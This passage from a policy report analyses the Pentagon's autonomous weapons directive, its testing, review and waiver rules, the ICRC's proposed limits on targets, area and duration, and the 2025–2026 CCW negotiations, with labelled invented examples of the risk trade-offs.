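missions without a single breach. To show that breaches happen on fewer than one mission in 100, testers need 161 clean missions for 80% confidence, 299 for 95% and 459 for 99%. To show fewer than one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, they need 2,995. A trial of 22 firings, the number the RAF used for Brimstone, would only rule out a breach rate above about 13%, even if every firing stayed within the limits. Simulations can supply many more trials, but only for conditions that the programmers thought to simulate.

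The 2023 directive makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre thought this work would help to determine how safe a weapon must be. The directive sets no threshold, and it defines minimising failure as reaching "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A failure rate that is acceptable for a missile protecting a crowded ship may well be too high for one searching a valley, so a single threshold for all weapons would make little sense, and a separate one for each weapon would be more useful.

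Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour, realistic enemy countermeasures and weaknesses to cyberattack. Before fielding, they must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Quick reprogramming is a sensible response to the kind of fault Waymo found in its fleet, but it can also introduce a new fault, as Waymo's software release did. The Pentagon therefore requires further tests to check that changes haven't weakened critical safety features.

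How much retesting takes place depends heavily on the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The 2012 version of the directive required testing for every new or revised operating state, but the 2023 version lets the director decide when retesting is needed. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The office might still order every retest it thinks necessary, but it would have fewer people to judge the results.

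### What senior officials check

Weapons that need senior approval normally go through two reviews. In the review before formal development, senior officials verify that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to objects that aren't targets. The last requirement was new in 2023. Scharre considers it important because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing.

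Before fielding, the officials look at evidence from tests, training and legal review. They also verify that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its environment or use that could cause failures. The time and area requirement isn't a separate item in this second review, so the officials don't have to confirm it specifically, though testers must still cover it because it is part of the general policy. A weapon bought ready-made would seem to need only the second review, so senior officials might never check that requirement by name.

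Four groups of weapons don't need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks by objects
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming a radar

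The time and area clause still applies to all four exemptions. The second exemption probably covers Patriot in automatic mode, provided an operator can intervene. That exemption excludes weapons that target people, but Scharre counts aircraft as objects. On that reading, the exclusion probably doesn't apply to Patriot, even though the Tornado it shot down had two men inside.

The 2023 version also widened the exemptions from review. Under the old rules, a supervised weapon was exempt only if it was on the base or vehicle it defended, so that people nearby could shut it down by hand. An exempt weapon can now be elsewhere on a network. Scharre notes that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles isn't even restricted to sudden or massed attacks.

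The 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft to be designed not to select new targets after losing their radio link. The 2023 version dropped this requirement. A drone designed to select new targets on its own after losing its link would now count as having an autonomous mode. Unless another exemption applied, senior officials would have to review it, and they could approve it.

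### Waivers and missing cases

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. Under the 2012 directive, three senior officials had to request a waiver together, but now any one of four can request it. The 2012 directive also did not allow the legal review to be waived. The new version drops that exception, though a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

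A waiver covers only the approval requirements, so the time and area clause still applies. A weapon rushed into a war under a waiver would have to stay within its commander's limits, but senior officials would not have checked whether it could.

There is little public evidence of how the reviews work in practice. Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed a review. In 2023, a spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming.

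The early lack of reviews may mean only that there was nothing to review, since in 2019 Congress's researchers didn't know of any American programme to develop lethal autonomous weapons. That explanation is weaker now, because Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, as one of several reported projects that could eventually need approval. But no public case yet shows whether a review has ever reduced a weapon's area or duration of operation.

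### When the tanks scatter

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends heavily on the definition of a "specific target group". A weapon that attacks only groups its operator has selected can be exempt from senior review, while one that searches for any tank generally can't. Scharre considers the definition, which the Pentagon added in 2023, the most significant clarification in the directive.

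In the example of the brigade whose drones find the tanks scattered on arrival, the operator clearly selected a group of tanks at launch. Shooting at an enemy tank will usually be lawful whichever unit it belongs to, but under the directive it matters whether the operator selected that tank or the swarm is now selecting targets itself.

The approval could be read as covering ten particular machines, each of which remains an approved target wherever it goes. That works if, for example, a surveillance drone tracked them as they dispersed. Otherwise, the swarm can only look for objects that match its tank profile, and some of those may never have been in the formation.

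An invented example shows how quickly the link weakens. Ten tanks scatter at up to 20 kilometres per hour, and the surrounding district contains one other tank for every 20 square kilometres:

| Time since anyone saw the formation | Area that may contain its tanks | Other tanks in that area | Share of tanks there that belong to the formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 9 km² | 0.4 | 96% |
| 10 minutes | 35 km² | 1.7 | 85% |
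| 20 minutes | 140 km² | 7 | 59% |
| 30 minutes | 314 km² | 16 | 39% |

A tank in the area after five minutes almost certainly belongs to the formation, but after half an hour it probably doesn't. It may instead be an enemy tank from another unit, an abandoned wreck, or a friendly tank that has advanced into the area.

A stricter answer is that the group stopped existing when the formation broke up, so the operator has to select again. This is easy to apply but wasteful if the tanks have only spread out by 200 metres. The most permissive answer is that the operator approved every tank within the search boundary. That is hard to reconcile with the definition, which excludes a "general class of targets", because limiting a class to an area doesn't make it a particular formation.

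The best reading is probably that a tank remains approved as long as someone or something can connect it to the formation the operator chose. The directive's treatment of homing missiles supports this reading. These missiles count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that only selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. In the example, that probability is high after five minutes and low after thirty, but the directive doesn't state how high it has to be.

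Commanders may not use a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without the approval that an autonomous weapon needs. A brigade commander who tells the swarm to hunt through the whole area could break this rule without any change to the software. Just Security adds that if the swarm then strikes unlawfully, it's unclear how far the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. Designers could reduce the problem by making the swarm turn back unless it finds several tanks close together near their last known position, but this would let some real targets escape.

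### How much the clause restrains the Pentagon

Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, reads the new clause to mean that the Pentagon "cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography". He is right that a drone that roamed indefinitely over an unlimited area would clearly break the policy. But almost any real weapon has limited fuel and range, so a ban on unbounded weapons excludes few. The clause matters more for a weapon that could physically exceed its commander's limits, because designers then have to build in a way to keep it within them.

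Human Rights Watch, which wrote its review with a Harvard Law School clinic, welcomed the geographic limit but thought the directive inadequate overall. It objected to the waivers, the change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" and the vague standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also wanted bans on weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control. The Pentagon states that minimising failure doesn't require that such weapons never engage targets. The United States has opposed a new treaty on these weapons and prefers voluntary commitments.

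Michael Horowitz, who wrote the 2015 introduction to autonomy with Scharre, worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. During the revision, he told Breaking Defense that the "fundamental approach in the directive remains sound". In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, he said the department had written the current version to adapt to new technology, and trusted the military to prioritise reliable weapons.

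There is a good case for flexibility, because a one-hour limit could be too short for a search at sea and far too long for a search in a town. Soldiers also have strong reasons to want reliable weapons, since an unreliable one may miss the enemy or kill their own side. But they don't always act on those reasons, as Patriot's long-standing identification problems showed, and the reasons are even weaker when the people at risk are foreign civilians.

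The Pentagon could keep different limits for different weapons and still require each approval to specify a maximum area, a maximum duration and the conditions covered in testing, so flexibility doesn't explain why these limits can go unstated. A commander who wanted to exceed them would then need new approval. Under the present rules, a longer search in the same environment might not count as a substantial enough change to require new approval.

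The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, and it sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. Some official descriptions make the policy sound stricter than it is. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop".

### A revision three months overdue

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days to issue it, making the deadline 3 September. No new version appears to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. The public therefore can't yet tell whether the time and area clause will survive.

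NSPM-11 doesn't mention that clause, and its general principles could support either outcome. It directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and blames earlier administrations for undue bureaucracy. But it also requires controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor an AI system and take corrective action as needed. A loitering munition with no radio link would have trouble meeting that definition unless its own fail-safe counted as corrective action.

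The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance under varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". A weapon that kept searching in snow because its designers thought it robust enough would conflict with a commander's limit on weather. There is no conflict if good performance includes recognising the snow and stopping. The new directive would need to make clear whether robustness means continuing to operate in such conditions or stopping.

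Senior review seems more likely to be weakened than the time and area clause, though this is only a guess based on the memorandum's emphasis on speed. Reviews take time and can stop a weapon entirely, while the clause does little to slow a programme down because it lets commanders choose their own limits. After the Pentagon rejected one AI supplier's restrictions on military use in February, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

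The order also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. The 2012 version could run for five years before someone had to renew, cancel or recertify it. Annual reviews could let the department respond to accidents much sooner, but they also give each administration regular chances to loosen the rules. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy in this field may be outdated within six months.

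CSIS wants the revision to treat targeting software as part of the weapon. At present, an AI program could recommend a building to an officer, who then fires an ordinary missile at it. The missile would stay within its time and area limits even if the recommendation was wrong. NOTUS mentions an American strike on a girls' school in Iran that reportedly resulted from outdated data labelling the school a military facility, an error that an area limit on the missile would not have corrected.

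### What Congress has added

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive. The notice must explain the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The law also covers waivers under any later version of the directive.

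This lets the committees learn of exceptions, though possibly only after commanders have used the weapon. The secretary doesn't have to report how large an area the weapon may search or for how long; the "duration" in the law is that of the waiver. If the new directive abolishes senior review, officials would have nothing to waive and so nothing to report.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next defence bill that would write the existing review process into law. Liang reports that it would also require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. Another provision would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

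A supervision requirement could restrict autonomous weapons more than the time and area clause does. Under the current directive, a weapon that loses its link can continue as long as it stays within its limits. If the Senate's wording requires supervision throughout a mission, a weapon like Harpy or a drone designed to keep searching while jammed would not comply. Much less would change if the wording only requires that a weapon be able to accept supervision when it has a link.

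The repository might be just as valuable, because it could supply the missing error rates. If it recorded how long each weapon searched, over what area and in what weather, officials could see whether failures increased with wider settings. A list of accidents alone would be much less informative, since ten failures in 20 missions would look the same as ten in 20,000.

The House committee's draft instead tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, and sets fewer specific requirements. In June, Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would get through Congress. Horowitz was relaxed about the revision but thought Congress could usefully put the human role in decisions about force into law. A statute would be harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself.

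Hegseth wants a single command to take charge of the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly operating by 1 October. Congress must authorise such a command, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if no law passes in time.

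The command is supposed to have some of the powers of an armed service, and its officials plan to discuss buying authority with Congress. Under the 2023 directive, the services develop and test weapons and submit them for review, while combatant commanders use them within the approved limits. The new command could end up doing both, as Special Operations Command already does. People who use a weapon may notice its faults sooner, but a command whose mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" uncrewed forces would also have to decide when its own weapons needed more testing or a smaller search area.

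## International proposals to limit targets, duration and area

The Pentagon lets commanders decide how large an area a weapon may search and for how long. The ICRC wants a treaty that would restrict those choices for every army. It has asked for binding rules since 2021, and its October 2025 position paper gives the legal reasoning. The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In November 2026 they agreed to work on an instrument for two more years, without deciding whether it would be binding.

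### Judging every strike in advance

The ICRC's argument starts from the premise that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, where or when. A pilot who drops a guided bomb on a bunker, by contrast, has chosen the target, the place and the time.

International humanitarian law still requires people to make judgements about each attack. They must direct it only at a lawful target (distinction), refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and do what is feasible to reduce that harm (precaution). Software can measure heat or compare shapes, but the ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgements because the law places these duties on them.

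Nobody chooses the targets after activation, so the user must make the judgements beforehand. The user can't know which of many possible strikes will happen, so the judgements have to cover all of them, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for any relevant changes the user could reasonably foresee, such as farmers returning to their fields at dawn.

A commander's staff might be able to assess the possible strikes in the valley, which include a tank on the open road, the same tank parked beside a farmhouse, and the lorry climbing slowly up the hill. If the munitions could search 5,000 square kilometres for nine hours, there would be far too many possible strikes for anyone to assess. The ICRC therefore concludes that users can meet their legal duties only under strict limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes.

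On this argument, limits reduce the number of lorries a weapon encounters and also make the situation simple enough for a person to think through before launch.

The ICRC wants users to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, a standard that is impossible to meet if taken literally. In the earlier invented example, the narrow settings still left a 12% chance of at least one false match, so a commander could not have given that assurance. Elsewhere the ICRC asks for a "reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects, which is more workable, but it gives no figure.

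### Why only objects that are military in themselves

To be a lawful target, an object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank contributes by its nature. A hill may contribute by its location, a bridge that enemy troops are about to cross by its purpose, and a hotel by its use while soldiers are staying there.

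The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, partly because the status of such targets rarely changes between activation and the strike. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts them with a civilian bus that an army borrows to move soldiers and returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes.

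A simple model shows how quickly this matters. Suppose that an army keeps each borrowed bus for $\tau$ hours on average, and that a bus is equally likely to go back to civilian use at any moment. The chance that it is still a lawful target $t$ hours after launch is then

$$P(t) = e^{-t/\tau}$$

If the average is six hours, the chance is 85% after one hour, 61% after three and 22% after nine. The chance stays above 95% only if the strike comes within about 18 minutes. A tank would almost certainly still be a military vehicle after nine hours, so a time limit that suits tanks could be much too long for buses.

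The other reason is that sensors can recognise such objects more easily. The ICRC contrasts an enemy submarine with a utility truck that soldiers have taken over. The submarine's sonar signature, shape and direction of travel differ from those of a merchant ship, so a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a strike. The soldiers' truck may look exactly like one that a family is using to flee. The law presumes that such a truck is civilian, and its shape on camera isn't enough to rebut that presumption.

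Under this restriction, a target profile can still match a friendly tank or a vehicle whose crew is surrendering. It can also match an abandoned wreck, whose destruction may offer no military advantage. The ICRC claims only that the risk is "significantly lower" with objects of this kind, which seems right.

An army that accepted the restriction would also be unable to use autonomous weapons against civilian vehicles carrying soldiers to the front, which both sides in Ukraine use. It would need weapons with a human operator for these targets. An operator's judgement is most useful for such targets, but enemy jamming may prevent the operator from controlling the weapon.

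### People, and the places where they live

The ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. A soldier can change from a lawful target to a protected person within seconds by being wounded or surrendering. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, others as an offer to negotiate. A soldier putting down a rifle may look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise it.

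A civilian's legal protection can depend on their intentions. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them keeps this protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it while doing so, even though the thefts could look identical. The ICRC adds that using large numbers of autonomous weapons that can't recognise surrender or injury might break the rule against fighting in a way that leaves no survivors.

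The wording that the ICRC proposed in August 2026 resembles the Ottawa definition of an anti-personnel mine. The proposal would ban weapons triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and any weapon whose target profile represents people. An army could still use a munition that kills a tank's crew if its target profile represents the tank. One reason to treat the crew differently is that, unlike a soldier on foot, they can climb out and move away from the object that triggers the strike.

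The ICRC would also confine autonomous weapons to situations where there are no civilians or civilian objects. Civilians move, so the harm from a strike depends on who is near the target at that moment. In cities, damage to power or water supplies can also hurt people far from the explosion.

Restricting targets is still useful when a weapon is confined to an area without civilians, even though every truck there is presumably military, because either limit can fail. If refugees drive into the area after launch, a weapon that attacks only tanks is much less likely to hit them than one that attacks trucks.

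The ICRC's proposed rule against using autonomous weapons where civilians are present is hardest to apply to air defence. Armies use automated interceptors to protect cities, where debris from an interception can fall on civilians. Read literally, the rule would forbid these interceptors there, even when holding fire would let a missile hit an apartment block. A workable treaty would probably need an exception for shooting down incoming missiles, with limits to protect passing aircraft.

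### What a self-destruct mechanism does not excuse

The ICRC accepts that its limits would leave "residual challenges". Even with a predictable weapon that attacks only objects, the user knows less about each strike than someone who picks the target. The 2020 study by SIPRI and the ICRC also recommended combining limits on the weapon, controls on the environment and human supervision.

In the ICRC's view, armies can't meet the duty of precaution just by fitting a self-deactivation device. The device eventually ends the danger but doesn't protect people near the target before then. Commanders must still gather current information, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and consider other weapons. If a piloted drone could do the same job and let a person call off the strike, the law may require the commander to use it.

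The ICRC argues that choosing a weapon that acts too quickly for anyone to intervene doesn't excuse a commander from taking precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. Where an army has two suitable autonomous weapons, it may have to use the one that an operator can stop. The ICRC wants weapons that nobody can supervise and switch off to have a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a back-up.

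The ICRC's argument is weaker for machine learning. It would prohibit weapons whose effects a user can't understand, predict and explain, and gives weapons that incorporate machine learning as a likely example. This is persuasive for a program that keeps learning after launch, since testers have examined an earlier version, but less so for a network that stays fixed after training. Testers can measure how often a fixed network confuses lorries with tanks, though the result applies only to conditions like those in the test.

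### When an attack begins

Many of the relevant duties apply to "attacks", which the law defines as acts of violence against the adversary. That definition doesn't settle when an attack begins if a munition searches for hours before striking, or whether four strikes by munitions from one launch are one attack or four.

| Interpretation | What it means for the four munitions over the valley |
|---|---|
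| Each attack begins when a munition selects its target | No person makes a decision at the moment the attack begins |
| The whole operation is a single attack | Staff may weigh the total civilian harm against the total military advantage |
| Each engagement is a separate attack that begins at activation | Staff must judge each possible engagement before launch |

The ICRC takes the last position. It points out that under Amended Protocol II, several rules normally reserved for attacks apply when soldiers lay a mine, not when someone steps on it. It also cites a 2021 SIPRI legal study on this question.

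Whether several strikes count as one attack or as separate attacks affects how much civilian harm a commander can justify. Suppose three munitions each destroy a tank without hurting any civilians, and a fourth would destroy a tank beside a full bus. If the four strikes are one attack, the commander can weigh all four tanks against the deaths on the bus, but if they are separate attacks, only the fourth tank can be weighed against those deaths.

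Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, emphasise the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that serve a single composite objective, such as disabling an air-defence system by destroying its radars. It would not let a commander add together the advantages of unrelated strikes just because the same weapon carried them out. This restriction is sensible because a longer search could otherwise make a harmful strike easier to justify by producing more successful ones.

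Sari objects that nobody can finish verifying a target before the weapon has found it, which also applies to Harpy. If verification has to continue until the strike, either a person must keep watching or the software must make the last check. Sari's 2026 paper therefore also addresses the claim that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because the ICRC also wants users to keep collecting information after activation where feasible, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be protected. But it insists that by the time of activation a person must know enough to judge the possible strikes and decide whether the weapon's own checks are adequate. That seems the better view, because nobody can make up for a poor decision at launch once the weapon is out of contact.

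### "Any tank" or a particular tank

The law also requires attacks to be directed at "a specific military objective". A class such as "tank" may not count as specific. On a strict reading, launching Harpy would be unlawful whenever its operators had no particular radar in mind.

A more permissive reading would allow a commander to approve every tank inside an area. Armies have long given similar orders, such as telling gunners to fire at any enemy tank that crosses a bridge. But a gunner sees each tank before firing and can notice if its crew is surrendering. An autonomous weapon fires when a tank matches its target profile, without a person looking first.

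The ICRC takes a position between these readings. It rejects "sweeping or anticipatory classification" of objects as targets but makes a partial exception for military objectives by nature. Under the ICRC's test, a commander who sends a weapon after troop carriers makes an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could foreseeably trigger a strike, or if the commander launches without knowing whether other objects could trigger one.

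An object class can be specific enough if the commander knows both the target profile and what is in the area. This test works fairly well for tanks in an empty valley but badly for a district of 5,000 square kilometres, where nobody could know enough about the other objects. It makes accurate information about false matches a legal matter as well as a technical one.

Diplomats in Geneva met the same difficulty when they tried to define these weapons. A UN transcript records one delegation supporting the ICRC's preference for the phrase "group of specific targets". That phrase suggests that someone has identified each target, whereas the Pentagon's "specific target groups" may require only that someone has identified the group. If a formation of tanks scatters, a swarm would have less freedom under the ICRC's wording to attack whatever tanks it finds.

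### Whether existing law is enough

The United States prefers something closer to guidelines, arguing that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. Russia, India and Turkey support this position (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Reuters).

There is a reasonable case for relying on existing law. It already prohibits indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon, and it lets a commander use wider settings at sea than in a town. Armed forces have also used some automated weapons under these rules for decades. Sari cites Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed to shoot down airborne threats and that more than twenty other states have adopted.

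The ICRC derives most of its proposed limits from existing law and thinks that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already produce many of them. This leaves it open to the objection that a treaty would seem to add little if the limits already follow from the law, and would take lawful options away from armies if they don't.

The ICRC argues that some rules should go beyond existing law, and that the others need writing down because states disagree about what the law requires. The disputes over when an attack begins and what counts as "specific" support this second point. Two armies could apply the same law to the same munition in good faith and set very different search areas. Phalanx is a poor guide to these disputes because a gun that fires at incoming missiles raises far fewer of them than a drone searching farmland.

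A treaty that required states to "limit duration" without setting a maximum would leave most of the disagreement unresolved. The restriction to military objectives by nature and the ban on targeting people would resolve more of it, because an outsider could check a weapon's list of targets against both rules.

The ICRC also argues for acting early. It cites the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the later ban on blinding lasers, both adopted before armies had used the weapons on the battlefield. These precedents are encouraging, but those bans were probably easier to agree on because armies had less to give up. Armies already use some autonomous weapons and expect a great deal from others.

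### The Geneva draft

In 2023 the CCW states told a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (UN 2025). The group was open to all member states and worked by consensus. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a "rolling text" and discussed the changes with governments and observers (Acheson 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). In late 2025 a draft UN General Assembly resolution urged states to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

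The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), puts all four settings in one clause. States should restrict what kinds of target a weapon may engage, for how long, over how large an area and how many times. A separate clause deals with a defined perimeter and military objects. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

| Setting | What the ICRC wants in a treaty | December 2025 text |
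|---|---|---|
| Object class | Only military objectives by nature, and never people | States should limit the types of target and restrict use to "military objects" |
| Area and time | Binding limits, with no figures given | States should limit both, with no figures given |
| Engagement cap | A binding limit on the number of strikes | States should limit the number |
| Civilians nearby | Use only where none are present | States should minimise the likelihood of harm |
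| Stopping the weapon | Supervision and a way to intervene wherever feasible, otherwise self-destruction | States should ensure timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism |

The clause uses "should", so its limits are recommendations. The December text has firmer language elsewhere, including a prohibition on using weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. A state could accept that prohibition and still argue that it didn't need a particular limit on area or time. The text was also provisional, as the group noted that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed, and the final instrument might not be binding.

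The wording on machine learning is narrower than the ICRC's. Under it, states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning in real time. That would stop a munition from widening its own search area, but it would not affect a fixed recognition network that performs badly in snow.

States also argued about whether the text should cover only "lethal" weapons. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, warned in its *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that this restriction could leave other autonomous weapons unregulated. The wording matters for limits on targets because a government might claim that a weapon for destroying radars isn't lethal. The December text partly addresses this by stating that a weapon isn't excluded merely because it can damage objects without killing anyone.

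The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists another rolling text from 5 June 2026, also a working document without legal force. The chair circulated a draft final report on 7 July. By then the restriction to military objects was gone, and the ICRC asked states to restore it as "military objectives by nature". The December phrase was vaguer because the law defines "military objectives" but not "military objects".

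Other parts of the July draft were stronger than the December text. The draft added a requirement that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be adequately predictable and reliable. It also kept four practical measures for human judgement and control. The second measure in December was the clause on targets, duration, area and engagements. That clause probably survived until July, because the ICRC proposed inserting its restriction straight after the second measure in the July draft.

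The last session began on 31 August. Le Poidevin reported that most countries at the meeting supported the draft but that the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions. The chair circulated a revised version on 3 September, and the group adopted its final report by consensus the next day, according to a UN (2026) transcript. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the result as heavily watered down but doesn't discuss the clause on duration and area. The adopted report isn't binding. The December clause shows what the group could provisionally accept at that stage, not necessarily what all the states adopted in September.

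### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Support for a treaty was broad before the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for one, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Of these, 66 belonged to the CCW, just over half of its members. The legal news service Jurist reported that, by the middle of the conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The second count used a looser test, so the higher number doesn't show that support had grown.

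Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations on a binding protocol. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, describes an earlier call by 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy. They wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Britain did not join the call, and Israel was among the states that opposed a timetable.

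A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin in September that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States had formally approached at least six countries for support. At the conference, it argued for voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and wanted any discussion to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

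The first day went badly. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports a dispute over the rights of observers, and Løvold writes that Russia blocked the agenda. The CCW decides by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal that every other member supports. Løvold, whose publisher Lex International campaigns for a treaty, gives this account of how the wording changed:

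| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
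| By 3:30 on Saturday | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its delegation reportedly insisted that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

The conference ended on Saturday 21 November with a mandate for the expert group to work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate may matter more than the loss of "negotiate" to anyone who wants limits on area, time and targets. The group can still write such limits into the instrument, but the mandate doesn't require it to.

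Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome of the UN talks a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called it a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

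The wording gives some support to the optimistic reading, because the new mandate is for an instrument and not just elements of one, as before. But the same states will be able to block it, and two years is a long time to wait when both armies in Ukraine are already testing or using these weapons.

Løvold argues that states serious about a treaty must now pursue one outside the CCW, as supporters of the mine ban did in 1996. They could then adopt the ICRC's limits on targets, area and duration without Russian or American consent, but the treaty would not bind either country unless that country joined.

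## Who bears the risk of wide and narrow settings

Governments find it hard to agree on limits for autonomous weapons partly because every limit moves danger from one group to another. If a commander keeps the search area small, the weapon is less likely to kill a farmer or a lorry driver by mistake. But an enemy missile launcher just outside the boundary survives, and may fire on the commander's troops or on a city behind them.

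After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon developed LOCAAS, a small flying munition, to hunt mobile missile launchers. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that LOCAAS could fly 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. It did well in tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially with a larger area or a longer search. A data link would have let an operator check the targets, but it would have cost more and created new weaknesses.

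That decision protected anyone who might have driven a lorry through the box. It also left the military with one fewer way to destroy launchers like those that fired Scuds in 1991, so people within range of such missiles still bore some of the risk.

Occasionally a narrow setting has few drawbacks. CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It did not attack surface ships, there was no civilian traffic at that depth, and allied submarine crews knew which areas to avoid. On land, targets and bystanders are usually much closer together.

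Wide settings endanger neutrals and friendly forces as well as enemy civilians. A larger search area at sea contains more merchant ships. In 2003, Patriot's broad criteria for identifying missiles were meant to protect the soldiers around the radar, but they put returning aircrews at risk.

### One weapon at two thresholds

A recognition threshold shows the trade most clearly, because changing it doesn't require a different weapon or a different mission. Suppose that over a whole campaign, munitions like LOCAAS come across 20 enemy missile launchers and 400 civilian lorries. Each launcher they miss goes on to kill four people on the commander's side, on average, and each lorry they strike has two people in it. All the figures are invented:

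| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers missed | 2 | 8 |
| Lorries struck | 12 | 2 |
| Deaths on the commander's side | 8 | 32 |
| Deaths in the lorries | 24 | 4 |
| Total deaths | 32 | 36 |

The two thresholds lead to similar numbers of deaths, but different people die. Three-quarters of the dead are in the lorries with the lower threshold, while almost nine in ten are on the commander's own side with the higher one.

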